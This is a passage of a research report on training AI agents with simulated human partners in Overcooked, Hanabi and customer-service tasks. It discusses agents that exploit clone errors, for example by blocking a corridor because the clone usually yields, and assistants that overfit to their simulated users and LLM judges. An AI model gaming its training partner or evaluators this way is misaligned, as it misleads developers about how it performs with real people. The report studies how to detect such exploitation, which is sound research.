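In Coordination Ring, the clone-trained agent usually adapted to the person's route when it carried onions. But when it carried a dish to collect a soup, it kept to the shorter path even if a person was in the way. It may have learned this from the clone's errors, since the clone may have given way more readily than people do, or its random actions when stuck may have cleared the path. But keeping to the shorter path could also be a good policy with people, since a finished soup is worth collecting quickly. Carroll and colleagues describe this behavior but don't test what caused it.

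**Harmless mismatch.** The clone may play better than people do, as in Hanabi, so every agent scores higher with the clone than with people. A more accurate clone would not have taught the agent to act differently.

**Weak reinforcement learning.** In one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, the clone-trained agent let its partner do most of the work. Carroll and colleagues attribute this to the training algorithm, which seems to have worked poorly for that position. When the second clone took that position and the clone-trained agent took the other, the pair outscored two self-play agents. This is also passive reliance, because the agent lost less reward by doing nothing when the clone worked hard. Even with the same clone, a better algorithm might have produced an agent that helped and scored higher.

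**Failure in unfamiliar states.** The agent may fail in situations that people create but the clone never did, because it had no training in them. This failure isn't exploitation, since the agent gained nothing from the clone's error during training.

These causes can occur together, but they call for different remedies, and a developer can test for each by changing one part of the training:

| Possible cause | Test | Expected result if it is the cause |
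|---|---|---|
| Reliance on errors | Correct the clone where its behavior differs from people's, then retrain | Score with people rises; score with the old clone falls |
| Harmless mismatch | Score agents that never trained with the clone | They show a similar difference between clone and people |
| Weak learning | Retrain with the same clone and a better algorithm or settings | Scores with both rise |
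| Unfamiliar states | Start some training games from states recorded when people play with the agent, but keep the same clone | Score with people rises; score with the clone changes little |

The last test is imperfect because the clone may behave strangely in the new starting states and give the agent new errors to exploit, so unfamiliar states could still be part of the problem even if the score with people does not rise.

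### The case for state coverage

Carroll and colleagues considered whether a clone helps only because it acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so that the agent practices in more states. If so, it may not matter whether the clone resembles a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because planners can handle any state and still did badly when their model of the partner was wrong. But they acknowledged that training on a wide enough range of states might recover most of the lost performance.

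Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tested this idea with self-play agents, first illustrating it with a guessing game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls two light bulbs, an even-numbered one that lights for a cat and an odd-numbered one that lights for a dog. Bob sees which bulb is lit and guesses the animal. He can always guess correctly by checking whether the bulb's number is even or odd, so they do not need to agree on a button. Yet agents trained in self-play failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with a randomly acting Alice got a perfect score with every partner.

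For Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents with different random seeds in ordinary self-play and another ten in self-play that started from a wider range of states. To collect these states, they had every pair of agents in the second group play together and saved every tenth state. Each agent then trained with itself from randomly chosen saved states, and the researchers repeated this process ten times during training. Both groups received the same total amount of training. No agent trained with a different one, so the agents could not develop shared conventions that way.

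The table shows average scores over 500 games, with each agent playing either with itself or with the other agents in its group:

| Layout | Ordinary training: with itself | Ordinary training: with others | Wider states: with itself | Wider states: with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
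| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Forced Coordination, the wider states cut the difference between scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners from 61 points to 8. They cut it by 58% in Counter Circuit and by 40% in Coordination Ring. Scores with unfamiliar partners more than doubled on the latter two layouts, and no pair failed completely any longer.

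Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor state coverage, not incompatible conventions, explains most of the trouble agents have with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked. This is convincing for Forced Coordination. But in Coordination Ring, agents also improved by 55 points when playing with themselves, and some found more efficient strategies. Part of their improvement with other partners may therefore come from better learning in general rather than from practice in the states that other agents create.

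These experiments involved neither people nor clones, and people may differ from trained agents in ways that saved states do not capture. Carroll and colleagues built a planner for an ideal partner. It could plan from any state, but it did badly with the second clone, largely because it planned for a partner that moved as efficiently as possible. Wider practice with fast agents would likewise not teach an agent to expect slow partners.

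Cramped Room shows another limit. Agents from different training runs cooperate almost perfectly there, so testing them with each other reveals no problem. But when Gessler and colleagues played with the agents released after the 2019 study, including the clone-trained one, they found that the agents could fail in this layout if a person left plates on several counters. The agents stood in a corner or repeatedly put down and picked up an onion, although they could still have made more soup. In the clone-trained agent, this looks more like a failure in unfamiliar states than exploitation, because standing in a corner is unlikely to earn points with any partner. It would still lower the agent's score with people, so a developer who looked only at the total score could mistake it for exploitation.

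*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) found that an agent trained with a varied group of self-play agents, and without human data, played better with a clone than an agent that had trained with a clone. The clone-trained agent still did better than one trained by ordinary self-play. Variety in training can evidently make up for a lack of human data in this game.

Training settings are another possible explanation for the loss. Reinforcement-learning algorithms often include an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its actions somewhat random. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High entropy leads to symmetry equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that the size of this bonus strongly affects how well independently trained agents play together in Overcooked, Hanabi and a third game. In the final simulations of Carroll and colleagues, the self-play and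 clone-trained agents both used a bonus of 0.1, while the population agents started at 0.5. Comparing the clone-trained agents with the self-play agents is therefore fairer in this respect than comparing them with the population agents.

The argument about coverage applies less well to games with hidden information. Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens in which some players cannot see which soup the team has to make, and a wrong delivery can lose points. In one of these kitchens, agents scored about 155 points when paired with themselves, whether or not they had trained from a wider range of starting states. When they were paired with other agents, the wider range raised the average score only from −55 to −17. Hanabi players also have to interpret each other's signals, so state coverage alone is unlikely to explain an agent's losses in that game.

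### Following both scores through training

More direct evidence of exploitation would come from measuring the same agent's return with the clone and with people throughout training. A developer would save the agent at regular intervals and let people play with the saved versions in random order, without telling them which version they had. Suppose the results were:

| Training steps | Score with the clone | Score with people |
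|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 80 | 70 |
| 4 million | 120 | 100 |
| 6 million | 150 | 95 |
| 8 million | 165 | 80 |

Between 4 and 8 million steps, this agent's score rises by 45 points with the clone and falls by 20 with people. Only the agent has changed, so a harmless mismatch could explain why scores are higher with the clone, but not why the score with people falls. Slow learning could not explain the fall either, because the agent keeps improving with the clone.

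The fall could still come from growing specialization. Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents, which trained without a clone, become very specialized and then do badly with people. An agent that trains with a clone could narrow its habits in the same way and forget how to handle other situations. To separate the two explanations, the developer could train a second agent with the same clone but start many of its games from states recorded in games with people. If its score with people also falls, reliance on the clone's behavior is the more likely explanation. The developer could test this directly by correcting the clone in the situations where the two saved versions act differently and then retraining.

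An agent may be exploiting the clone even if its score with real people never falls. It can learn to exploit the clone while also improving its general skills, so its score with people keeps rising but ends up lower than it would have with a better clone. In the customer service experiment by Zeng and colleagues, which used a second language model in place of people, the decline appeared only late in training.

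This comparison needs people only for evaluation, so it requires much less human play than training with them. Suppose scores vary between games with a standard deviation of 40 points. A developer would need about 63 games per saved version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one soup (20 points) at the 5% significance level. Eight versions would require about 500 games per layout, or a little over eight hours of play at one minute per game. By the same calculation, a study with 20 people per agent, about the size of the 2019 groups, could reliably detect only differences of about 35 points or more on a single layout.

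It is unclear whether any study has made this comparison with real partners. Carroll and colleagues published the clone-trained agent's scores during training, but only for games with its training partners. People played only with agents that had finished training.

The playhouse experiments in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* come fairly close to answering this question. They tracked both the reward from a learned model of human judgments and the agent's success on a task that a program scored automatically. The modeled reward rose steadily, and reinforcement learning roughly doubled the initial cloned agent's success rate. This is evidence against severe exploitation of the reward model on that task, but success under an automatic rule is not the same as success with a person. In the same experiments, agents trained directly on automatic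 task rewards did well on the automatic tests but struggled with people.

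## Whether a held-out human proxy catches the problem

Tests with people are slow, so most studies first score an agent with a held-out proxy, a second clone that the agent never trained with. Researchers split the recorded games into two parts, fit a clone to each, train the agent with the first clone and score it with the second. If the agent has learned to exploit mistakes that only the first clone makes, its score should fall with the second. But mistakes that both clones make will raise the agent's score in the test just as they did in training.

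### What the two clones share

For each Overcooked layout, Carroll and colleagues randomly split the games into two groups, fitted five clones to each group with different random seeds, and then picked one clone from each group by hand. The two clones learned from different games but had almost everything else in common.

| What both clones share | Error it can cause in both |
|---|---|
| Players from the same crowd-work site, who played only with each other | No evidence of how people react to a trained agent |
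| The same layout | Situations that rarely arise there are scarce in both halves of the data |
| Removal of games with very low scores | Few examples of how people recover from trouble |
| The same 64 features of the current kitchen | No memory of what the partner did earlier |
| The same network design and training settings | Similar guesses in unfamiliar situations |
| A random action after three steps in one position | The same artificial way out of a standoff |

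In the corridor example, the training clone steps aside for a blocking agent 90% of the time, but people do only 30% of the time. A held-out clone with the same features and equally few blocked corridors in its data might step aside 80% of the time. Blocking would then earn 0.8 · 130 + 0.2 · 40 = 112 points with the held-out clone, compared with 100 for ordinary play. The blocking agent would therefore score higher on the test, even though it earns only 67 points with people. An agent that relies on the random-action rule to clear its path will also get past the held-out clone.

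Carroll and colleagues chose the pair by hand so that the held-out clone earned slightly more than the training clone, because they expected a clone to play worse than the person it imitates. This makes the test partner's skill more realistic, but a more skilled partner also raises an agent's score, which can hide part of the drop that the test is meant to measure.

The check catches some failures. It exposed the planning agent that got stuck in loops with the held-out clone, and it correctly ranked the clone-trained agent above the self-play agents. But Carroll and colleagues thought the training clone was very likely closer to the held-out clone than to a real person. They also found that it was much worse at predicting the actions of the people in their user study.

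### How much of the error a second clone reveals

The effect of shared mistakes is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let e₁ be the amount by which the first clone overestimates an agent's return with people, and e₂ the same for the second clone. If both errors are normally distributed around zero with the same spread and have a correlation of ρ, then

E[e₂ | e₁] = ρ · e₁.

In the earlier selection example, the best of 20 equally good agents scored about 19 points too high. With a correlation of 0.7, it will score about 13 points too high with the second clone, so about two thirds of the overestimate remains. The developer sees a drop of 6 points and may wrongly conclude that the problem was small and that the new score is right.

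Dividing the drop by 1 − ρ would recover the full 19 points, but a developer can't estimate ρ from the two clones alone. Estimating ρ requires knowing how each clone's scores differ from scores with people, and the proxy was supposed to make tests with people unnecessary.

Larger datasets don't solve this problem if they come from the same source. A correlation of 0.7 means that 70% of the variance in each clone's errors comes from causes the clones share, and 30% from causes specific to that clone, such as which games it learned from. If training on four times as many games cuts the clone-specific variance to a quarter and leaves the shared variance unchanged, the correlation rises to 0.90.

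| | Original data | Four times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimate with the first clone | 18.7 | 16.5 |
| Overestimate with the second clone | 13.1 | 14.9 |
| Drop that the developer sees | 5.6 | 1.6 |

The clones have improved, but the overestimate with the second clone has grown because the choice among the 20 agents now depends more on errors the two clones share. A small drop can therefore mean that both clones are accurate or that they are wrong in the same way.

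These figures also assume that the developer consults the second clone only once. A developer who tries 20 training settings and keeps the agent with the best held-out score is using the second clone for selection. In the simple example, the held-out score would then be 19 points too high, instead of the score with the first clone. If the developer keeps adjusting the agent until the held-out score improves, the agent is in effect being trained on the second clone. A fresh check would need a third clone fitted to unused games, and 16 games per layout do not divide well into three.

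### The warning about clone-trained agents

Liang and colleagues warned in 2024 that an agent trained against a human proxy can easily exploit the held-out score, making it a poor measure of how well the agent performs with people. In their main results, they therefore scored such agents only with people, 80 of whom they recruited online.

The GAMMA paper does not measure exploitation directly, but an appendix contains a partial test. It compares an ordinary clone-trained agent with one trained by GAMMA, a method that uses a generative model to produce a new partner for each game. The version tested learned first from simulated players and then from a small amount of human data. On the Counter Circuit layout, the GAMMA agent learned faster, but its final score with the held-out clone was no higher than the clone-trained agent's. With people, it averaged 91.1 points and the clone-trained agent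 53.5, a 70% difference that did not appear in the final scores with the held-out clone.

On a second, more complicated layout, where players can make onion or tomato soup, the averages with people were 93.1 and 85.3, and the difference was not significant. The clone-trained agent also did better with people on this layout than all three agents trained directly with simulated populations, the best of which averaged 64.0.

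Liang and colleagues attribute the tie in the held-out test to the clone-trained agent having learned to exploit a human proxy. This is plausible, but the agent had also practiced with a narrower range of partners, so it may instead have been unprepared for the states that people created.

They also tested both agents with self-play agents that neither had trained with, and GAMMA did better, as it had with people. But GAMMA's generative model had learned from similar simulated players, so this test may favor GAMMA for the same reason that the held-out clone favors the clone-trained agent. The result therefore doesn't establish that self-play agents are better test partners than a clone.

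The held-out clone was more useful for agents that had not trained with a clone. For each of three methods of building a simulated population, Liang and colleagues compared agents trained directly with the population to agents trained with a generative model of it. The agents trained with the generative model did better overall when paired with the held-out clone. They also did better on average with people, for all three methods on both layouts, and five of the six differences were significant.

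### Five test games and 73 people

Zhang and colleagues still used the split-data check in their Overcooked study, published in November 2026. They trained one clone on about 70% of the human games that Carroll and colleagues had released in 2019 and a held-out clone on the rest, reusing the data processing and cloning code of Liang and colleagues. The split left five test games for each of four layouts and three for Forced Coordination.

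Five games contain at most ten players. A situation that comes up in one game in ten has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of not appearing in any of the five. With only three games, that chance is 73%. In the simple model above, the average overestimate depends only on the errors that the held-out clone shares with the training clone. The held-out clone's other errors make any single comparison less reliable, so it could rank two agents wrongly even if neither exploits it.

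None of the agents in this study had trained with a clone, which avoids the problem Liang and colleagues described. Zhang and colleagues assigned each of their 73 human participants to either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Each person played one 200-step game with each of six kinds of agent, in random order. For each game, the researchers drew the agent at random from eight training runs so that the result would not depend on one lucky run. No one played Forced Coordination, the layout with the weakest proxy.

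Studies that use the same recordings are easier to compare, but their proxies also share errors. If every laboratory fits its clones to the 2019 games, proxies from different laboratories are not independent tests of a finding.

### Hidden proxies in Hanabi

The Hanabi challenge of Dizdarević and colleagues keeps its four human proxies, two for each number of players, on a server and allows each registered experiment one run of 1,000 games, which limits repeated selection. The server sends the agent only the information a player in its seat would have.

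The 1,000 games give a fairly precise estimate of how well the agent plays with the proxies. Some selection bias remains, because the top entry on a long leaderboard is likely to be one that benefits by chance from the proxies' errors.

Even though the proxies are secret, they are still models of humans. Secrecy also does not make their errors independent of those in a team's own clone, because all the recorded players used the same website and followed the same conventions, which its community had developed.

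Dizdarević and colleagues tested how human the proxies are in three ways. First, they paired them with the plain clones they had started from. These teams mostly either coordinated very well or failed completely, which suggests that the proxies had kept the clones' conventions and that the clones were still fragile. Second, they checked the proxies' predictions on human games outside the training data. In two-player games, the human move was among a proxy's four most probable moves 95% of the time. Third, they compared two habits with those in the human data:

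| | People, two players | Proxies, two players | People, three players | Proxies, three players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a card's color and number known when played | 0.44 | 0.43 and 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 and 0.44 |
| Share of turns with a hint, when one was available | 0.47 | 0.45 and 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 and 0.46 |

The averages are close, but a proxy could give the right number of hints at the wrong times. The data on habits come from games that the proxies played with copies of themselves, and the data on predictions come from games between people. Neither kind of game shows how a proxy responds to an agent with unfamiliar conventions, which is the situation in the challenge. The proxies take the history of the game into account, so they can respond to an unexpected move, but it is unknown whether they respond as a person would.

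### Testing assistants with other simulated users

Developers of conversational assistants can run a similar check by replacing the simulated user, but the result can depend heavily on the replacement. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained two copies of a small Qwen model on retail customer service tasks, one with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as the customer and the other with the larger gpt-oss-120b. After four passes through the training tasks, each copy did better than the other when tested with the customer it had trained with, by 3.9 percentage points with gpt-oss-20b and 8.8 with gpt-oss-120b. A developer who tested with only one of these customers would have preferred the agent that trained with it. The evidence is weak, since each agent comes from a single training run and the test had only 34 tasks, each tried three times.

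Testing with more simulators reduces the influence of any one simulator's peculiarities. The *MIMESIS* evaluation used nine user models, including three simulators released by other projects. But averaging over nine proxies removes only the errors that differ between them. If each proxy's errors correlate at 0.7 with the training partner's, the average of all nine will still overrate the agent in the earlier example by 13 points.

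### A comparison with 283 people

Suh and colleagues provide the clearest test of whether scores with other simulators predict results with people. In May 2026, they trained several copies of one assistant, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and changed only the simulated user. All the users came from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

- The **prompted** user followed instructions to play a person with a given goal.
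- The **prompted user with a real opening** began with a message that a real person had written.
- The **prompted user with personas** also began with a real message, and in each conversation it followed a randomly chosen description, such as an impatient user or a careless typist.
- The **fine-tuned** user learned from the human messages in about 269,000 conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots.

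Conversations lasted up to five turns. Two other language models scored how helpful the assistant had been, and the average of their scores was the reward. For the held-out proxy, Suh and colleagues fine-tuned another simulated user on about 225,000 other WildChat conversations, which came from a different period and mostly involved newer chatbots. This proxy was trained on far more data than any in Overcooked.

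The table shows the average judge scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the original assistant and three of the trained ones:

| User in the test | Original assistant | Trained with prompted user | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Prompted, real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Prompted, personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
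| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned, held out | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the prompted user scored almost the same as the one trained with the fine-tuned user when both were tested with the prompted user, but almost 10 points lower when both were tested with the held-out user. A developer who tested only with the training partner, as earlier studies of this kind had done, would have missed this difference.

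Another assistant, which serves as a baseline, trained without a simulated user by learning to write single replies to recorded human conversations. The assistant trained with personas scored 0.3 points above this baseline with its own training partner but 4.1 points below it with the held-out user. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored above the baseline with both its own partner (by 1.6 points) and the held-out user (by 1.9 points), so there is no sign that it relied on peculiarities of its partner.

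Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a personal statement, or a creative piece such as a story. Each person worked with two unnamed assistants for at least five turns. Both assistants replied to every message, the person chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
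|---|---|---|
| Trained with prompted user vs. original | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user vs. original | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user vs. trained with prompted user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the prompted user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points, but people liked its replies only about as much as the original assistant's. Scores from the held-out user correctly identified the best of the three assistants, but they still showed a gain of 11.9 points for the assistant trained with the prompted user. Evaluating with the held-out user instead of the training partner therefore removed only about 40% of the apparent improvement.

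Judge scores and human choices are on different scales, so comparing them takes some care. With the held-out user, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user gained 21.7 points over the original. If people's preferences rose in proportion to these scores, its 58.1% win rate would imply a win rate of about 54.4% for the assistant trained with the prompted user. That is just inside the confidence interval, so a small real gain is still possible. On the same assumption, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user should have won about 54% of the direct comparisons between the two, but it won 57.3%. Both results suggest that the held-out score was too high for the assistant trained with the prompted user.

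The judges may be part of the reason, because the same two language models scored the conversations in training and in the tests with other users. An assistant that had learned to write replies that these judges score highly would keep this advantage with any user. Suh and colleagues knew that an assistant can overfit to its judges, and they used three different ones for a separate test on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 recorded human conversations, each with a checklist for the assistant's next reply. The original assistant satisfied 51.1% of the items, the one trained with the prompted user 53.6%, and the one trained with the fine-tuned user 61.5%. By this measure, training with the prompted user achieved about a quarter of the gain from training with the fine-tuned user, compared with more than half in the held-out test.

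WildBench came closer to the human result, although it has no simulated user. It differs from the held-out test in its judges, conversations and scoring, so the experiment does not show which difference mattered. People compared only three of the assistants. The held-out user and WildBench both indicate that real opening messages and personas help, but Suh and colleagues did not test either of the assistants that used them with people.

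## Edge-case tests and adversarial partners

An agent's score with a held-out clone is an average over whole games, so rare situations hardly affect it, and the held-out clone may handle them as badly as the training clone does. Developers can instead create rare situations and decide what a good partner should do in them.

### Tests with one right answer

Knott and colleagues took this idea from software engineering, where programmers write unit tests to check that a program gives the correct output for a chosen input. They had first tested their Overcooked agents with real people, but people's play varied so much that they would have needed very large samples to detect differences between the agents.

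Each of their tests starts from a prepared situation in the kitchen and gives the agent a limited time to do the right thing. They wrote three kinds:

| Kind of test | What is unusual | Examples, with the right response |
|---|---|---|
| State | The kitchen or the agent's own position | A finished soup stands on a counter (deliver it); the agent holds an object it can't use (put it down) |
| Partner | What the partner is doing | The partner blocks a dispenser (take the object from a counter instead) |
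| Memory | The partner's behavior over time | The partner has stopped playing or acts at random (take over its tasks) |

In one state test, a pot needs an onion and the partner is already holding a dish. The agent is in the best position to fetch the onion, so it passes if it picks one up and puts it in the pot. Knott and colleagues left out ambiguous situations, such as the same scene with an empty-handed partner, where fetching a dish could be just as sensible.

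In one test, the agent is in the way of a partner who is carrying soup to the serving counter and never yields. The agent passes if it moves aside. It would probably fail if it had learned to push past a clone that usually gives way.

Knott and colleagues varied the starting positions in each test, because small changes that should not matter can alter what a trained agent does. They also looked for more edge cases by watching their agents play and by joining in and deliberately behaving oddly.

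They used four new layouts and recorded 28 to 31 human games for each. For comparison with the tests, they calculated each agent's average score with 20 validation partners, made up of ten held-out clones and ten versions of the hand-built planner described earlier. They also tested the human models themselves:

| Human model | State tests | Partner tests | Memory tests | Average score with validation partners |
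|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best clone | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |
| Planner fitted to human games | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |
| Planner set to be as capable as possible | 86% | 95% | 75% | Not reported |

The clone and the fitted planner differ by less than a third of a soup in average score, but by 60 percentage points on the state tests. A developer can therefore use such tests to check a clone before training anything with it. The planner also passed many memory tests although it has almost no memory, so those tests measure more than memory.

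### What the tests showed about trained agents

None of the trained agents scored above 65%, though they date from 2021 and later training methods might do better. Every agent had a network with memory, and Knott and colleagues trained each type with five random seeds.

Starting training games from states recorded in human play raised scores on nearly all kinds of tests, but the average score with the validation partners stayed level for agents trained with clones and fell for agents trained with planners. A developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that the change was useless or harmful. Neither measure involves people, so the experiment does not show which better predicts how the agents would do with human partners.

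Training with 20 clones instead of only the best of them raised both the test scores and the average score. All 20 learned from the same human games with different random seeds, so the improvement required no additional human data. Training with groups of planners did not help and often made the agents worse. Knott and colleagues suspect that the planners differed too much for an agent to learn to work with all of them.

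A mixed group of ten clones and ten planners did about as well on the tests as 20 clones but had a clearly higher average score. The validation partners were also half clones and half planners, which probably favored the mixed group. Knott and colleagues looked at each layout separately and found that the whole advantage came from Bottleneck, a kitchen with a corridor that only one cook can pass at a time.

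An agent may fail a test because it exploits its clone's errors or because it never practiced in that situation. A developer could investigate by replacing the scripted partner with the training clone. If the clone steps back when the agent blocks the soup carrier, and the pair scores well, the agent probably learned to block because of the clone's error. If the agent also does badly with the clone, lack of practice is more likely.

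Even an agent with a perfect score would have been tested only on the cases the developers thought of or came across while playing. An automated search for bad partners could find others.

### Why an unrestricted adversary is useless

The obvious search trains a partner to make the agent's score as low as possible. This works in competitive games, where opponents try to do that anyway. In Overcooked, the partner can simply stand at the serving counter so that no soup is ever delivered. In the report's notation,

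min_H′ V(π, H′) = 0

for every agent π in a kitchen where this is possible. The result does not distinguish good agents from bad ones. Training against such a partner is equally pointless, because every action earns the same reward of zero.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage. They observed it in a game where two players should collect coins of the same color. An unrestricted adversary collected no coins, so all seven agents they tested with it scored zero, including some that had earned nearly the maximum in training.

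Lauffer and colleagues solve this by requiring the adversary to be a best response to at least one possible partner. This rules out standing at the serving counter all game, which is not a best response to any competent cook. To enforce the requirement, they train the adversary only to score well with a third agent, the manipulator. The manipulator learns to play so that the adversary, by adapting to it, becomes a bad partner for the agent being tested.

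In the Cramped Room layout of Overcooked, a self-play agent earned 240 points with itself but only 4.6 with an adversary found this way. The agent's strategy relied on both cooks circling the kitchen clockwise. The adversary went counterclockwise, which is a sensible strategy, and the two blocked each other.

However, a sensible strategy is not necessarily one a person would use. A person who met the agent head-on would probably soon change direction. The requirement also excludes much of what people do, such as pausing or fetching the wrong object, because such mistakes are not a best response to any partner.

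Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, let the adversary choose only among partners that a fixed generative model can produce. The adversary selects the model's input but can't change the model, which learned from cooperative games. This was not enough on its own, since an adversary that minimized the score still chose partners such as one that stood in a corner. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore reward it for

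V(P, P) − V(π, P),

which is how much better the partner P does with a copy of itself than with the agent. A partner that never cooks earns nothing with its copy, so choosing it brings no reward. A partner that earns 150 points with its copy and 60 with the agent is worth 90.

In a study with 40 people, an agent trained against this adversary scored 38% higher than the best earlier method on a layout with two kinds of soup, but the two methods did not differ significantly on Counter Circuit. The generative model had learned from simulated cooks, so the restriction kept partners cooperative but not necessarily humanlike.

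### Plotting harm against distance from human behavior

A more direct restriction limits how far the partner may depart from human behavior. The search then solves

min_H′ V(π, H′) subject to D(H′, H) ≤ δ,

where D measures the distance between the adversary H′ and a person H, and δ is the largest distance allowed. No single value of δ is clearly right. If it is too small, the search finds only ordinary partners, and if it is too large, it finds saboteurs. Repeating the search for many values of δ shows how quickly the agent's score falls as its partner becomes less humanlike.

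In the earlier corridor example, the clone steps aside for a blocking agent 90% of the time. Suppose the adversary can change only this probability, and the developer measures the adversary's distance from the clone because no person is available for comparison. An agent that plays normally never blocks the corridor, so the adversary can't affect it.

| Largest distance from the clone | Lowest return, blocking agent | Lowest return, ordinary play |
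|---|---|---|
| 0 | 121 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 103 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 85 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 67 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 100 |

A developer can see from the table that the blocking agent depends heavily on its partner giving way, even without knowing how often people do. But the table does not show which row describes people. Real people step aside 30% of the time, which puts them at a distance of 0.6. A developer who trusted the clone and allowed a distance of only 0.2 would still prefer the blocking agent, because the clone's error makes ordinary human responses to blocking look unusual.

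### The frontier for an assistive robot

He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, ran this kind of search on a simulated robot arm that scratches a person's itch. Only the person knows where the itch is. The robot earns reward for scratching the right place and loses reward for touching the body elsewhere. The person was also simulated, by a policy trained together with a robot. An ordinary robot trained to help this simulated person succeeded almost every time.

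To measure distance, He and colleagues trained a network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the original person's movements from the adversary's. An adversary's naturalness is the share of its movements that the discriminator attributes to the original person. The adversary's harm is the robot's loss of reward, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

Instead of fixing δ, they trained each adversary to maximize

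−V(π, H′) − λ · D(H′, H).

With λ = 0, the adversary is trained only to cause harm, while a large λ keeps its behavior close to the original person's. He et al. trained 54 adversaries per robot, concentrating on the values of λ where naturalness changed most. They plotted harm against naturalness and drew a line, the natural-adversarial frontier, through the outermost points. A smaller area under this line means a more robust robot. Computing one frontier took 648 processor-core hours.

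Many adversaries with naturalness between 0.4 and 0.8 made the ordinary robot fail. He and colleagues compared it with three alternatives:

| Robot | Area under the frontier | Success with the original simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.630 | 100% |
| Trained with three simulated people | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM, which infers a person's habits from recent movements | 0.668 | 95% |
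| Ordinary robot retrained on failures from the search | 0.473 | 100% |

He and colleagues write that existing methods improved robustness, but PALM's area is larger than the ordinary robot's. They retrained on the failures, mixing in harmful but fairly natural adversaries for 15% of the training. This reduced the area by a quarter without lowering the success rate. The same kind of search supplied the training partners and measured the improvement, so the gain with other partners could be smaller.

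They also checked the frontier with people in virtual reality. Eight newcomers used two of the robots normally, and one of the researchers tried to make the robots fail. At any level of naturalness, the search had found more harmful behavior than any of these people produced. The researcher found the robot with the larger area easier to break, because extending an arm sent it into an unstable spin. Fifteen other people compared users' and adversaries' movements that had similar naturalness scores, and judged both about equally close to the original person's movements.

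These checks are encouraging but small. He and colleagues fitted the measure of naturalness to only 40 simulated recordings, about ten minutes in total. A developer could use recordings of real people instead, but the original Overcooked data contain only about 45 minutes per layout. If nobody in those recordings got annoyed at a cook who kept cutting in, a discriminator would score annoyance as unnatural, and the search would avoid it. The gaps in the data that made the clone unreliable therefore also affect the frontier.

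Their discriminator also has no memory, so it scores each moment separately. In Overcooked, a cook standing at the serving counter looks normal at any one moment. An adversary that stood there for the whole game could therefore get a high naturalness score, and the search would again find partners that sabotage the game.

### Difficult simulated users

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, also searched for bad partners, this time for conversational agents. Their simulated user is hard to help but still wants the task done. One part of the simulator tracks which of the user's goals are complete, another plans what the user does next, and a third writes the message. The search changes only the planner's instructions. A language model reads failed and successful conversations and suggests variations, such as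 revealing information later, and the search keeps the best ones for the next round. Each task gets its own search of 20 conversations.

A conversation's score for the adversary is

−(share of subtasks completed) − 5 · (1 − C),

where C is 1 for a valid conversation and 0 otherwise. In a valid conversation, the user provides all the necessary information, stays consistent, makes progress and sounds natural. The agent's complete failure is worth only 1 point to the adversary, so the penalty of 5 makes any valid conversation better than any invalid one.

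Sharma and colleagues tested three language models on 50 tasks from each of three customer service benchmarks. The table shows how often an agent would complete a task in all four of four attempts, first with a standard simulated user and then with the adversarial one:

| Agent | MultiWOZ (travel and booking) | τ-bench retail | τ-bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 53.2% → 16.8% | 7.6% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
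| kimi-k2.6 | 82.0% → 38.4% | 32.0% → 0% | 20.0% → 7.2% |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 91.6% → 62.0% | 32.0% → 10.0% | 24.4% → 7.6% |

Success in a single attempt fell less. For example, gemini-3.8-flash dropped from 94.0% to 85.6% on MultiWOZ. The search picks the most harmful valid user it can find for each task, so these figures don't predict how the agents would do with typical customers.

Language models judged 90% to 100% of the adversarial conversations to be valid at the first attempt. The search used feedback from these judges, so it may have found behavior that they accept but people would find odd. On MultiWOZ, a hand-written user who asks for services the agent can't provide lowered all three agents' results more than the users found by automated search did. With gemini-3.8-flash, 98% of the hand-written user's conversations were also valid.

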